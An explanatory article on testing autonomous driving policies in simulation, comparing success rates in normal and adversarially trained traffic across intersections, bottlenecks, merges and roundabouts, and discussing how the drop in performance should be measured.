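# Measuring how much a driving policy degrades in adversarial traffic

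## What is measured when a driving policy meets adversarial traffic?

A driving policy is a program that turns what a vehicle observes into steering and speed commands. Developers test these programs largely in simulation, because road tests are expensive and the most informative situations are rare and dangerous to stage. A common robustness test runs the policy in normal simulated traffic, then in traffic designed to make it fail. The drop in performance depends on the policy, but also on how the other vehicles drive and what the tester counts as a failure.

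### The policy and the simulator

The ego vehicle is the one the policy controls, and all the others are background vehicles. *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a policy as the strategy by which an agent infers its best action, and notes that the agent's observations may not fully reflect the true state of the road. Some policies work from raw camera images. *Zero-shot Transfer Learning of Driving Policy via Socially Adversarial Traffic Flow* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2023) instead tests policies on four road layouts in a simpler two-dimensional simulator. The policy receives the lane geometry and the recent positions, headings and speeds of nearby vehicles, but not their intended routes. It returns a target speed and a steering angle, and the simulator computes where the car moves. This cycle repeats until the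 car arrives, fails or reaches a time limit. One such run, from its starting situation to its end, is called an episode.

In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions affect what it observes next, so if it brakes late, the car ahead appears closer in the next observation. In an open-loop test, the policy receives recorded observations that stay the same whatever it plans, and the tester compares its planned path with the one the human driver took. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, acknowledge that open-loop errors are easy to compute and reproduce, but find that they often don't capture how well a policy avoids collisions or recovers from its own mistakes. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) proposes that one reason is a "snowball effect", in which a deviation too small to matter over four seconds can grow into a failure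 on a route that lasts minutes.

Current benchmarks fall at different points between the two. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that the first version of the NAVSIM benchmark rolls a single plan forward for a few seconds in a scene that does not respond. Bench2Drive, which runs in the CARLA simulator, is fully closed-loop and has reactive traffic. Testing how a policy copes with an attack requires a closed loop, because the policy must have the chance to escape danger by braking. But closing the loop for the ego vehicle does not guarantee that the background vehicles respond to it.

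### Normal traffic

A traffic flow is the set of background vehicles together with whatever drives them, and the baseline flow is the non-adversarial one in which the tester measures normal performance. The simplest widely used flow follows the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a formula for following the car ahead. Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, give a car's acceleration as

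acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (s\*/s)²], where s\* = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab)).

Here v is the car's speed, v₀ its driver's desired speed, s the gap to the car in front and Δv the rate at which that gap is closing. The constants a and b are the maximum acceleration and a comfortable rate of braking, and δ, which is 4 in the paper, controls how acceleration fades as the car nears v₀. The last term in the brackets represents braking, and it grows quickly once s falls below the desired gap s\*. With the paper's values (T = 1.6 seconds, a = 0.73 m/s², b = 1.67 m/s²), the desired gap for a car travelling at 20 m/s behind another at the same speed is 32 metres plus the standstill distance s₀. If the car is closing at 5 m/s, the desired gap is about 45 metres longer.

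This braking rule makes the model collision-free, but only in the single-lane motorway traffic it was designed for. The equation does not account for a car arriving from the side. An IDM car therefore reacts to the ego vehicle only when the simulator treats the ego as the car in front, and it reacts only by changing speed. Zhang and colleagues add that the model's stop-and-go driving slows the whole flow in dense traffic.

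A more responsive kind of traffic comes from multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many simulated vehicles learn together by trial and error. Each adjusts its driving to raise a reward, typically one that grows with speed or progress and shrinks with crashes. Peng, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, found that vehicles trained only on their own reward tend to rush into the middle of an intersection and jam it. Their remedy, a method called CoPO, borrows an idea from social psychology. Social value orientation (SVO) is an angle that says how much a driver weighs others' rewards against its own:

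training reward = cos(SVO) × own reward + sin(SVO) × others' reward.

A driver with a social value orientation (SVO) of 0° is selfish, and one at 90° cares only about others. At 45° the driver weighs its own reward and others' rewards equally, and at −90° it gains only from others' losses. To calculate others' reward, Peng and colleagues average the rewards of nearby vehicles, while Zhang and colleagues average over all the other vehicles. In SocialComm, Zhang and colleagues' own baseline flow, each vehicle also receives the SVOs of the vehicles around it.

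Vehicles trained in this way can respond to the ego by steering as well as by changing speed, but they are far from accident-free. At the intersection Peng and colleagues built, about 79% of CoPO vehicles reached their goals, compared with 60% of vehicles trained only on their own reward. "Normal" traffic in these tests means traffic without an attack, and a policy can fail many baseline episodes in it.

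The remaining common choice is to replay recorded traffic, moving each background vehicle along the path it originally took. This is realistic until the ego vehicle does something the original driver did not, because the other cars do not respond to it. *AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran four driving models through the same scenes with replayed and with reactive traffic. Under replay, 39 to 47% of episodes ended in a collision, mostly because a replayed car ran into the back of an ego vehicle that had left its recorded path. Across 656 paired episodes, letting the other cars brake reduced collisions that were not the ego's fault from 195 to 9, but did not significantly change the number that were. Whether the reactive cars drive like real ones remains untested.

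*Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) still uses replay for testing, on the grounds that reactive cars would make the ego's results depend partly on the accuracy of the model driving them. *DriveE2E* (2025) accepts cars that never react in order to get real trajectories and reproducible runs. Replay is reasonable for comparing models on identical scenes, but it is worse for measuring degradation, because needless rear-end collisions lower the baseline and leave less performance to lose.

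### Traffic built to cause failures

The most direct attack trains the background vehicles to maximise −R_ego, where R_ego is the ego vehicle's reward. *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) trained several adversarial agents together to make a rule-based driver fail. The policy under test usually stays frozen during this training. *Adversarial Deep Reinforcement Learning for Improving the Robustness of Multi-agent Autonomous Driving* (Sharif and Marijan, 2021) holds that policy's weights fixed while the adversarial car learns, which reduces a two-player game to an ordinary problem with one learner.

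A car with no objective except −R_ego has no reason to drive sensibly. It may swing into the opposite lane and ram the ego, as Zhang and colleagues point out, in disregard of rules that the ego obeys. Several methods therefore give each background vehicle a stake in its own journey and have it maximise

−R_ego + α × R_own, with α ≥ 0.

The constant α sets how much the attacker cares about its own driving. At α = 0 it tries only to reduce the ego's reward. At α = 1 it values a point of its own reward as much as a point taken from the ego. When α is large, it behaves like an ordinary selfish driver, hindering the ego only when that sacrifices little of its own reward. In Zhang and colleagues' version, R_own rewards speed and penalises failures such as leaving the road, but it omits the penalty for collisions, so the attacker incurs no direct penalty for a crash with the ego.

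The same objective fits the SVO scheme, with the ego's reward in place of "others' reward" and an angle of −arctan(1/α). A pure attacker is at −90°, α = 1 gives −45°, and α = 3 gives about −18°. In their adaptation of Wachi's FailMaker method, Zhang and colleagues draw a separate angle for each vehicle between −90° and 90°, to avoid excessive attacks and add variety. Some cars in this adversarial traffic therefore have positive angles and are rewarded when the ego does well.

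They also built a gentler traffic flow, SocialCommAdv. They froze the driving skills of the SocialComm vehicles and trained only the layer that passes SVOs between vehicles, so that background vehicles near the ego act on a false SVO for it. This attack can provoke only manoeuvres that the vehicles learned in cooperative traffic.

Other methods leave the background driver untrained and look for a dangerous path. Geng, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Driving in Corner Case*, run each recorded traffic segment twice. In the first episode all the surrounding vehicles replay the recording while the policy drives the ego, and the platform stores the ego's path. A prediction model trained on real traffic then proposes 32 candidate paths for one adversarial vehicle, each with a probability. Every candidate gets the score

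score = probability × (collision term)^w × smoothness term,

where w is a weight, the collision term shrinks with every time step before the candidate path first hits the ego's stored path, and the smoothness term penalises jerky motion. The vehicle follows the highest-scoring path in the second episode.

Because the factors multiply, an early collision cannot easily make up for a path's low probability. Suppose the collision term shrinks by a tenth per step, w is 1 and two paths are equally smooth. A path with probability 0.10 that collides at the fifth step scores 0.10 × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.066, while one with probability 0.02 that collides at the first step scores only 0.02. The method's weakness is that it targets the path the ego took in the first episode, so the attack may miss if the ego drives differently in the second.

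*From Attacks to Curricula* (2026) describes related methods that directly optimise a background vehicle's path until it collides with the ego, and warns that adversarial scenarios can be unsolvable. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) fine-tunes the scenario generator against each ego policy to exploit that policy's weaknesses, so two policies given the same adversarial test may face different traffic.

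### What counts as success

Zhang and colleagues count an episode as a success when the ego vehicle gets through the interaction zone, where the vehicles' paths conflict, before time runs out. An episode ends early as a catastrophic failure if the ego vehicle collides with another vehicle, leaves the drivable area, strays too far from the planned route, or enters the wrong lane. The safety rate is the share of episodes with none of these failures. The crash rate counts only episodes in which the ego vehicle collides, so it is not simply 100 minus the success rate.

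A vehicle can fail without hitting anything or breaking a rule, for example by waiting at the edge of a busy intersection until the time limit. Suppose that out of 100 episodes the ego vehicle crosses in 80, fails catastrophically in 12 and times out in 8. Its success rate is 80%, but its safety rate is 88% because timeouts count as safe. Measuring both rates matters in adversarial traffic because background vehicles can defeat a cautious policy by blocking it without touching it.

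Speed is the ego vehicle's average over an episode, which Zhang and colleagues report as a percentage. It shows differences that success rates miss, since, as Peng and colleagues note, a group of vehicles can reach a high success rate by driving very slowly. However, their success rate covers every vehicle in the traffic flow, while a test of one policy counts only the ego vehicle's outcomes.

Tests on recorded traffic often use route completion, the share of the recorded route that the ego vehicle covers. An ego vehicle that crashes 70% of the way along scores 0.7. Geng and colleagues also report segment completion, the share of traffic segments that the ego vehicle finishes, on which the same run scores 0.

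### Four road layouts

The layouts in the 2023 study test the ego vehicle in different ways. At an intersection without traffic lights, it has to cross or turn through traffic from other directions, and the drivers must work out who goes first. Peng and colleagues call their version the most difficult of their environments. It has four arms, allows U-turns and starts with 30 vehicles. In one adversarial episode from Zhang and colleagues, the cars ahead bunch together so that the ego vehicle cannot pass, and then one cuts in and forces it to stop.

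A bottleneck is a stretch where the road narrows and vehicles have to yield or queue. The ego must choose a lane early enough and fit into the line. An adversarial car can slow down and occupy the lane the ego was about to take. The ego may still get through, but later and behind the others.

In a merge, the ego must find a gap in another stream of traffic and rely on the car behind to give way. Vehicles are much closer together in this layout than in the other three, which leaves little room for error. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the cooperative flow with the adversarial one in an example merge, the car that had yielded collided with the ego instead.

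A roundabout combines several of these tasks. The ego must merge into circulating traffic, keep its place there and leave at the right exit. The roundabout of Peng and colleagues has four arms and two lanes, and starts with 40 vehicles.

For any of these layouts the drop is the baseline value minus the adversarial value. At the intersection, one policy tested by Zhang and colleagues succeeded in 81.6% of episodes in SocialComm traffic and in 51.0% in FailMaker traffic, which gives

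drop = 81.6 − 51.0 = 30.6 percentage points,

although the same two figures also allow the loss to be stated as a share of the baseline or as a rise in failures.

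## How much did policies lose at intersections, bottlenecks, merges and roundabouts?

The 30.6-point loss at the intersection is one of 32 drops that Zhang and colleagues published in April 2023, covering four policies on four layouts in two kinds of adversarial traffic. Their study is a good starting point because it tested the same policies on the same cases in every traffic flow and reported each layout separately. It is not a guide to current driving software, because its policies are modest neural networks trained on a single graphics card. Even in friendly traffic, the best of them completed the merge in only 84.8% of episodes. The learned policy in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) merged without a collision in all 500 of its test scenarios when the surrounding vehicles followed IDM or learned policies. The traffic differed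 between the two merges, so the gap between those figures reflects both better driving and a different test.

### Three flows, four policies and 200 cases

In SocialComm, the baseline flow, the vehicles receive each other's true SVOs. These all lie between 0° and 90°, so no vehicle gains from another's losses.

SocialCommAdv falsifies only the ego vehicle's SVO, so the background vehicles still coordinate with each other. A vehicle that wrongly takes the ego for a considerate driver might pull out in front of it, expecting it to give way. Vehicles too far away to affect the ego keep the ego's true SVO.

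FailMaker has no such restraint, because training on the attack objective directly shapes its vehicles' steering and speed. Wachi's original method used one or two attackers. Zhang and colleagues' version has as many vehicles as the other flows, so they surround the ego, although about half draw positive angles and are rewarded when the ego does well. In both adversarial flows, the attackers and an ego policy trained in turns, with one held fixed while the other learned.

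The four tested policies trained only in ordinary traffic, each in one type: IDM, MACAD (in which every vehicle pursues only its own reward), CoPO or SocialComm. Each policy trained on all four layouts at once, with an equal number of simulator processes per layout, so a weak result on one layout does not come from less training there. Zhang and colleagues excluded policies trained in adversarial traffic because those had learned to resist it and would have made the degradation harder to measure.

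Each layout had 200 cases, fixed in advance, with different routes, starting positions and SVOs. Every policy ran each case ten times with different random seeds, so each success rate is based on 2,000 episodes and the whole table on 96,000. Success rates below are percentages, and drops are in percentage points from SocialComm.

| Layout | Policy trained in | SocialComm | SocialCommAdv | Drop | FailMaker | Drop |
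|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | IDM | 76.5 | 74.8 | 1.7 | 55.2 | 21.3 |
| | MACAD | 83.6 | 82.6 | 1.0 | 52.1 | 31.5 |
| | CoPO | 81.6 | 78.8 | 2.8 | 51.0 | 30.6 |
| | SocialComm | 87.2 | 85.2 | 2.0 | 51.4 | 35.8 |
| Bottleneck | IDM | 52.0 | 50.8 | 1.2 | 20.6 | 31.4 |
| | MACAD | 75.2 | 73.6 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 70.6 |
| | CoPO | 71.6 | 69.8 | 1.8 | 6.5 | 65.1 |
| | SocialComm | 91.2 | 85.2 | 6.0 | 2.4 | 88.8 |
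| Merge | IDM | 64.5 | 62.8 | 1.7 | 9.2 | 55.3 |
| | MACAD | 71.2 | 69.6 | 1.6 | 9.1 | 62.1 |
| | CoPO | 70.1 | 66.2 | 3.9 | 10.0 | 60.1 |
| | SocialComm | 84.8 | 80.2 | 4.6 | 8.4 | 76.4 |
| Roundabout | IDM | 75.0 | 72.8 | 2.2 | 19.6 | 55.4 |
| | MACAD | 73.6 | 71.6 | 2.0 | 29.6 | 44.0 |
| | CoPO | 82.1 | 80.8 | 1.3 | 21.0 | 61.1 |
| | SocialComm | 87.8 | 84.7 | 3.1 | 17.0 | 70.8 |

Every policy did worse in both adversarial flows on every layout. Averaging over the four policies gives one row per layout:

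| Layout | Baseline success | Drop in SocialCommAdv | Drop in FailMaker | Success left in FailMaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 82.2 | 1.9 | 29.8 | 52.4 |
| Bottleneck | 72.5 | 2.7 | 64.0 | 8.5 |
| Merge | 72.7 | 3.0 | 63.5 | 9.2 |
| Roundabout | 79.6 | 2.2 | 57.8 | 21.8 |

Under FailMaker, policies lost about 30 points at the intersection and roughly twice as much at the bottleneck, merge and roundabout. Each of the four policies lost the least at the intersection. The order of the other three settings is less certain. The bottleneck and merge look tied at a mean loss of 64 points, but only because the IDM-trained policy lost 31.4 points at the bottleneck, where its baseline was already only 52%. Without that policy, the mean losses are 74.8 points at the bottleneck, 66.2 at the merge and 58.6 at the roundabout.

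In SocialCommAdv, mean losses differ between layouts by about one point, too little to rank them. Most of the bottleneck mean of 2.7 comes from the SocialComm-trained policy, which lost 6.0 points. The other three policies lost 1.5 points on average, less than they lost at the intersection.

### Why the layouts differ

Policies lost the least at the intersection, where their mean baseline was highest (82.2%), so a lower baseline cannot explain the small loss.

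In the merge and at the intersection, success rates in FailMaker traffic depended little on the policy. Baseline success rates in the merge ranged from 64.5 to 84.8%, but under attack all four policies fell to between 8.4 and 10.0%. At the intersection, the spread between policies shrank from 10.7 points to 4.2. On these two layouts, a policy's drop is roughly its baseline minus a constant, which seems to depend on the road and the attack. The bottleneck and the roundabout preserved more of the difference between policies, with spreads of 18.2 and 12.6 points under attack.

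In Zhang and colleagues' example episodes from SocialCommAdv traffic, it took a group of cars to stop the ego vehicle at the intersection, but one well-placed car was enough to delay it at the bottleneck and to hit it in the merge.

These observations come only from single episodes, and Zhang and colleagues describe none for the roundabout or for FailMaker traffic. Any explanation of FailMaker's much larger drops is therefore inferred from the road geometry.

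The most plausible explanation is that an intersection offers more ways past a blocker. All traffic at a bottleneck has to go through the same narrow stretch, so a vehicle that holds that stretch holds up everyone behind it. An intersection is wider, and its routes differ. A right turn crosses fewer streams than a left turn, and a car that cannot cross now may find another opening a few seconds later, elsewhere in the junction. If this is right, there may be some among the 200 intersection cases where the attackers cannot make the ego fail, which would also explain why all four policies kept a success rate of 51 to 55%. Results for individual cases would settle the matter, because the ego would succeed in the same cases under every policy if the road protected it, and in different cases if the policies' driving did.

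*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) makes a distinction that suggests the same explanation. Two vehicles whose paths meet at a conflict point are crossing if they take different directions afterwards, and merging if they follow the same route. To go first, the ego has to reach the conflict point before the arriving vehicle and still have room to brake behind the vehicle in front. The two vehicles separate after a crossing, but after a merge the arriving vehicle is right behind the ego, so an attacker gets a second chance. The bottleneck and the roundabout both contain merges in this sense, so the three layouts on which policies lost the most to FailMaker are the three on which the ego has to share a lane with the traffic it has just negotiated with. With only four layouts, though, many other groupings would fit the figures too.

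There is some direct evidence that closeness matters in the merge. Zhang and colleagues measured the success rate of the whole flow there at six traffic densities. As density rose, success fell much less in SocialComm than in the other non-adversarial flows, where it fell steeply. They left FailMaker out of this experiment because its success rate was already so low. SocialComm's advantage in the merge was almost as large in safety as in success, which implies that vehicles there mostly failed by crashing or leaving their lane and seldom by running out of time.

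Ordinary crowding may add little, however, once a capable attacker is present. *ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested left turns across oncoming traffic, where one trained adversary caused a collision in 89% of runs. With 30 or 50 ordinary vehicles added, the collision rate rose to 91%. This does not contradict the merge experiment, because the turn was at an intersection and a rate of 89% leaves little room for an increase, but it does show that the effects of density and attack need not simply add up.

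Another possible explanation for FailMaker's large drops is that its traffic barely works for any vehicle. Measured as a whole flow, it had the lowest overall performance of the six flows that Zhang and colleagues compared, by a wide margin on almost every layout. The simulator removes crashed vehicles, so only vehicles that are still running can block the road. A narrow stretch full of cars getting in each other's way will stop the ego even if none of them is targeting it, while a wide intersection will jam less easily. The success rates cannot separate this from a targeted attack, because they don't distinguish an ego that crashed from one that waited until time ran out. The ego's safety rate on each layout would help separate the two, as would a comparison with a non-hostile flow that performs as badly as FailMaker.

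### Do other studies rank the layouts the same way?

*Game-theoretic Modeling of Traffic in Unsignalized Intersection Network for Autonomous Vehicle Control* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2019) simulated a four-way intersection, a T-shaped intersection and a roundabout, all without traffic lights, and found the roundabout the easiest. The simulated vehicles use level-k reasoning, a game-theory model in which drivers reason to different depths. A level-0 driver plans as though all other cars were stationary. A level-1 driver assumes that everyone else is level-0, so it expects nobody to yield and drives cautiously. A level-2 driver assumes that everyone else is level-1, so it expects them all to yield and drives aggressively. Each vehicle plans one second ahead in quarter-second steps, choosing from six manoeuvres, such as braking hard or turning left.

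Tian and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes for each combination of layout, driver types and number of vehicles, and counted an episode as a success if the ego vehicle neither collided nor got stuck in a deadlock. The success rate fell as they added vehicles. It was lowest when an aggressive ego vehicle met only aggressive drivers, because each expected the others to stop. Of the three layouts, the roundabout had the highest success rate, which they attributed to roundabouts reducing conflicts between streams of traffic.

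In ordinary traffic, the 2023 figures are close to this. The mean baseline was 79.6% at the roundabout and 82.2% at the intersection, and two of the four policies did slightly better at the roundabout. The gap widened under attack, when success fell to 21.8% at the roundabout and 52.4% at the intersection. Tian and colleagues did not test anything like FailMaker. Even their most aggressive drivers are heading for their own exits, and none of them gains from the ego's failure. A roundabout removes head-on and crossing conflicts by sending all vehicles the same way round, and it works well as long as they are trying to leave. But it also puts them all on one ring, where a hostile car can hold up the ego at the entry, alongside it and again at the exit. This last point is an inference, but it shows how policies can do well on a layout in normal traffic and still degrade badly there in adversarial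 traffic.

Tian and colleagues describe two roundabout failures that took little hostility to cause. In one, the ego and a cautious car each waited for the other at the entrance, and the ego moved too late to avoid the episode being counted as a deadlock. In the other, a rule-based ego stopped on the ring to yield to a car on its right. Because that car was still far away, an aggressive driver on the ego's left expected the ego to continue, did not slow down and hit it.

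A more recent study reverses the 2023 order. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Adversarial Testing of Autonomous Vehicles with Adjustable Confrontation Intensity*, used a single adversarial vehicle and five levels of hostility. An angle α, which runs from 0 to 90°, sets the level:

reward = sin(α) × adversarial reward + cos(α) × efficiency reward + penalty and collision terms.

The adversarial reward pays the vehicle for slowing the ego down, braking hard close to it and occupying the road ahead of it. At the two lowest levels a collision costs the adversary a point, and from the third level upwards it earns one. The vehicle has only three actions, which are to slow down, to hold its speed and to speed up. Guo and colleagues tested the same rule-based driver, a variant of IDM that also anticipates where paths will cross, on three layouts. These are its task success rates in percent:

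| Layout | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 98 | 100 | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Highway lane change | 100 | 100 | 58 | 46 | 34 |
| Merge | 100 | 100 | 92 | 82 | 84 |

From the lowest level to the highest, the driver lost 98 percentage points at the intersection, 66 on the highway and 16 in the merge. Every percentage in the table is even, which is consistent with runs of 50 episodes, so the small rise in the merge between levels 4 and 5 may come from a single episode. The difference between losing 98 points and losing 16 is far too large to be due to chance.

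The reversal makes sense if the number of ways past a blocker depends on the attacker as well as on the road. In the intersection episodes that Guo and colleagues illustrate, the adversary crawls or stops in the ego's own lane at the two highest levels, and the rule-based driver runs into it. A single car that can only change its speed is well suited to blocking a lane but not to spoiling a merge, because it can close the gap in front of it or the one behind it but not both, and the ego can use the other. In the 2023 merge, the neighbouring cars were also FailMaker vehicles, packed close together, and they could steer. The drivers under test were different too, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. It does show that the 2023 table cannot be used to conclude that merges are the worst layout, or intersections the safest, in general.

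Roads can be compared more cleanly when the attacker stays the same, and *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) comes close to that. It describes an adversary trained on recorded city driving and then applied, without retraining, to recorded highway and roundabout traffic. The adversary produced few impossible situations in either setting. At the roundabout, however, a larger share of the preventable encounters required hard braking, and responsibility was harder to assign. This agrees with the 2023 result in that an adversary makes roundabouts demanding, but it describes the kind of encounter the adversary creates, not how much less often the policy succeeded.

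### What one average over layouts hides

The mean of all 16 FailMaker drops in the 2023 table is 53.8 points. No layout's own mean is within four points of it, and the intersection is 24 points below. The figure also depends on how often each layout appears. Zhang and colleagues ran equal numbers of cases on all four, but a test with 70% of its cases at intersections and 10% on each of the other layouts would have given

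0.7 × 29.8 + 0.1 × (64.0 + 63.5 + 57.8) ≈ 39.4 points,

and one with 10% at intersections and 30% on each of the others would have given 58.6. The policies and the attack are the same in both cases, and nobody has driven any better.

Averaging across layouts can also hide differences that would matter to a developer choosing a policy for a town with many roundabouts. Over the four layouts, the MACAD-trained policy lost an average of 52.1 points to FailMaker and the CoPO-trained policy lost 54.2. At the roundabout, the MACAD-trained policy lost only 44.0 points, while the CoPO-trained policy lost 61.1. The order reversed at the bottleneck, where the MACAD-trained policy lost 70.6 points and the CoPO-trained policy lost 65.1.

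Averaging across manoeuvres can also hide differences between attacks. Ruan and colleagues compared methods of generating dangerous scenarios on eight kinds of manoeuvre, averaging over three driving policies. Two of the older methods, Learning-to-Collide and AdvSim, had nearly equal overall collision rates, at 58.4% and 58.6% of runs. On right turns, however, Learning-to-Collide caused collisions in 59% of runs and AdvSim in 29%. When an obstacle appeared during a turn, the rates were 9% and 33%. These rates have no normal-traffic baseline, so they don't show how much the policies degraded, but averaging can hide differences in degradation just as easily.

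Ruan and colleagues also report a case where the policy with the lower average collision rate did worse in some types of scenario. They retrained a policy on scenarios from their own method and, separately, on scenarios from another method, ChatScene, then tested both versions on held-out routes. The version trained on their own scenarios collided in 7.2% of runs on average, and the ChatScene version in 13.4%. Most of that difference came from lane changes, where the ChatScene version collided in 55% of runs and theirs in 12.5%. With an obstacle on a straight road, the ChatScene version collided in 5% of runs and theirs in 20%.

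Attacks that change a driving model's input instead of the traffic have similarly uneven effects. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) makes small changes to the data a model receives and measures how far the model's predicted path then strays from an expert's. It reports that these changes added more error at tight curves, lane merges and complicated junctions for every model it covers, and therefore warns against relying on aggregate robustness figures.

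Even a figure for a single layout averages results from quite different tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulated cases graded by risk, and ran each case three times. At the roundabout, it collided in 6.7% of runs when it was entering and in 46% when it was already on the ring and another vehicle entered. At the intersection, it collided in 2.6% of runs when it made an unprotected left turn and in 55.6% when another vehicle turned left across its path.

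Liu and colleagues trace some of the roundabout crashes to the system applying a rule too rigidly: when it has the right of way, it does not slow down for an aggressive driver until that driver is already in its path. The same habit might help explain the difference between the two kinds of left turn, but it cannot fully explain it, because right turns show the opposite pattern. The system collided in 32.4% of runs when it turned right itself and in 2.8% when another vehicle did. These figures do not measure a loss under attack, because there is no matching set of normal runs and the risky cases were not equally hard for every task. They do show how much a layout's result can depend on its mix of routes. If the system made the turn in 90% of left-turn cases, the collision rate over those cases would be about 8%. If another vehicle turned across its path in 90% of them, the rate would be about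 50%. The 200 intersection cases of the 2023 study also mix routes, so the mean drop of 29.8 points could include routes on which FailMaker had almost no effect and others on which hardly any episode succeeded.

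## Should the loss be stated in points, as a share of the baseline, or as added failures?

Every loss in the tables above is in percentage points, but the same two success rates can also be used to calculate it as a share of the baseline, a multiple of the baseline failures or a change in the odds of success. Two losses that are equal on one measure can differ fivefold on another. Medical researchers have debated which measure to use for decades, since clinical trials also compare how often something goes wrong under two conditions, and several of their arguments apply to driving tests.

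### Four measures from two success rates

Let S₀ be the success rate in the baseline flow and S₁ the success rate in the adversarial flow, both as fractions between 0 and 1. Then

drop = S₀ − S₁

relative drop = (S₀ − S₁) / S₀

failure ratio = (1 − S₁) / (1 − S₀)

change in log-odds = ln[S₀ / (1 − S₀)] − ln[S₁ / (1 − S₁)].

The odds of success are the number of successes per failure, and the last formula compares their logarithms. Here are the four measures for five results from the 2023 study by Zhang and colleagues:

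| Layout | Policy trained in | Adversarial flow | Success (%) | Drop (points) | Relative drop | Failure ratio | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | CoPO | FailMaker | 81.6 to 51.0 | 30.6 | 37.5% | 2.66 | 1.45 |
| Merge | IDM | FailMaker | 64.5 to 9.2 | 55.3 | 85.7% | 2.56 | 2.89 |
| Merge | CoPO | FailMaker | 70.1 to 10.0 | 60.1 | 85.7% | 3.01 | 3.05 |
| Bottleneck | SocialComm | SocialCommAdv | 91.2 to 85.2 | 6.0 | 6.6% | 1.68 | 0.59 |
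| Bottleneck | IDM | FailMaker | 52.0 to 20.6 | 31.4 | 60.4% | 1.65 | 1.43 |

The drop in points is the number of extra failures per 100 episodes, so it is the figure to use for estimating how many more trips will fail. Dividing 100 by the drop gives the number of episodes per extra failure, which is 3.3 for the intersection result.

If the attack never turns a failure into a success, the relative drop is the share of would-be successes that the attack turned into failures. Huitfeldt (2022), in *Mindel C. Sheps*, traces the case for this measure to Sheps, a physician and biostatistician. She argued in 1958 that a harmful exposure such as smoking can kill only people who would otherwise have survived, so those people belong in the denominator. The entomologist W. S. Abbott had proposed an equivalent formula for insect sprays in 1925.

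The proviso may not hold in traffic, because one of the FailMaker vehicles that gain from the ego vehicle's success might let it through a gap that it would have missed in normal traffic. Suppose a policy completes 70 of 100 cases in the baseline flow, and the attack spoils 63 of them but rescues 3 of the other 30. The policy now completes 10, so its relative drop is 85.7%, although the attack spoiled 90% of its successes. Unlike a doctor, who cannot observe the same patient both with and without a treatment, a tester can run the same case in both flows and look for rescues.

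The failure ratio is the policy's failure rate under attack divided by its baseline failure rate. Huitfeldt points out that a relative fall in survival corresponds to the share of some group that came to harm, but a relative rise in deaths does not. The ratio is most useful for policies that rarely fail. A policy that goes from 99.9% to 99.8% success has lost only a tenth of a percentage point, but it fails twice as often. However, *Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, a guideline for medical researchers, warns that relative effects reported alone can lead readers to overstate the effect on a rare outcome.

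The change in log-odds treats successes and failures alike, since swapping them only reverses its sign. However, the overall change may not be a weighted average of the changes on different kinds of route. *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference* (Colnet, Josse and colleagues, 2023) shows this problem with a medical example. For driving, suppose half of the routes are easy and half are hard, and an attack cuts success from 90% to 50% on the easy routes and from 50% to 10% on the hard ones. The odds of success fall by a factor of 9 on each kind of route, but by a factor of only 5.4 overall, as total success falls from 70% to 30%. The drop in points is 40 on the easy routes, on the hard routes and overall. Relative drops and failure ratios do average correctly if each group is weighted by its share of the baseline successes for relative drops, and by its share of the baseline failures for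 failure ratios.

### Losses that match on one measure only

The two merge results have the same relative drop but differ by 4.8 points. We would expect this if the attack stops a fixed share of the episodes a policy would otherwise complete, here about six in seven. Colnet and colleagues compare a harmful effect of this kind to Russian roulette. *Shall we count the living or the dead?* (2021) sets out conditions under which the relative loss stays the same across groups of patients. The main condition is that whatever makes a patient vulnerable to the treatment is unrelated to that patient's risk without it.

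FailMaker does not seem to meet that condition. If it stopped six in seven would-be successes for every policy, the SocialComm-trained policy would have kept a success rate of about 12.1% in the merge, but it kept only 8.4%. At the bottleneck, the four policies' relative drops range from 60.4% to 97.4%. The match between the two merge results is probably a coincidence.

The two bottleneck results in the table have nearly the same failure ratio, although the SocialComm-trained policy lost 6.0 points to a mild attack and the IDM-trained policy lost 31.4 to a severe one. Per 100 episodes, failures rose from about 9 to 15 for the first policy and from about 48 to 79 for the second. A reader who saw only "1.7 times as many failures" would not know that the first policy still gets through in most episodes while the second fails in most of them.

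### Floors and ceilings

A policy cannot lose more points than it scored at baseline, so a policy with a higher baseline can lose more. That is why drops in the FailMaker merge followed the baselines so closely. The SocialComm-trained policy started 20.3 points above the IDM-trained one and lost 21.1 points more.

Once success is close to zero, a stronger attack can barely lower it further. The SocialComm-trained policy completed 2.4% of its episodes at the FailMaker bottleneck, so even a perfect attack could have raised its drop only from 88.8 to 91.2 points. Guo and colleagues tested a rule-based driver whose success rate at the intersection fell to zero by the fourth level of hostility, so their results could not show whether the fifth is more dangerous. In their merge, the driver scored perfectly at the two lowest levels, which hid any small difference between those attacks.

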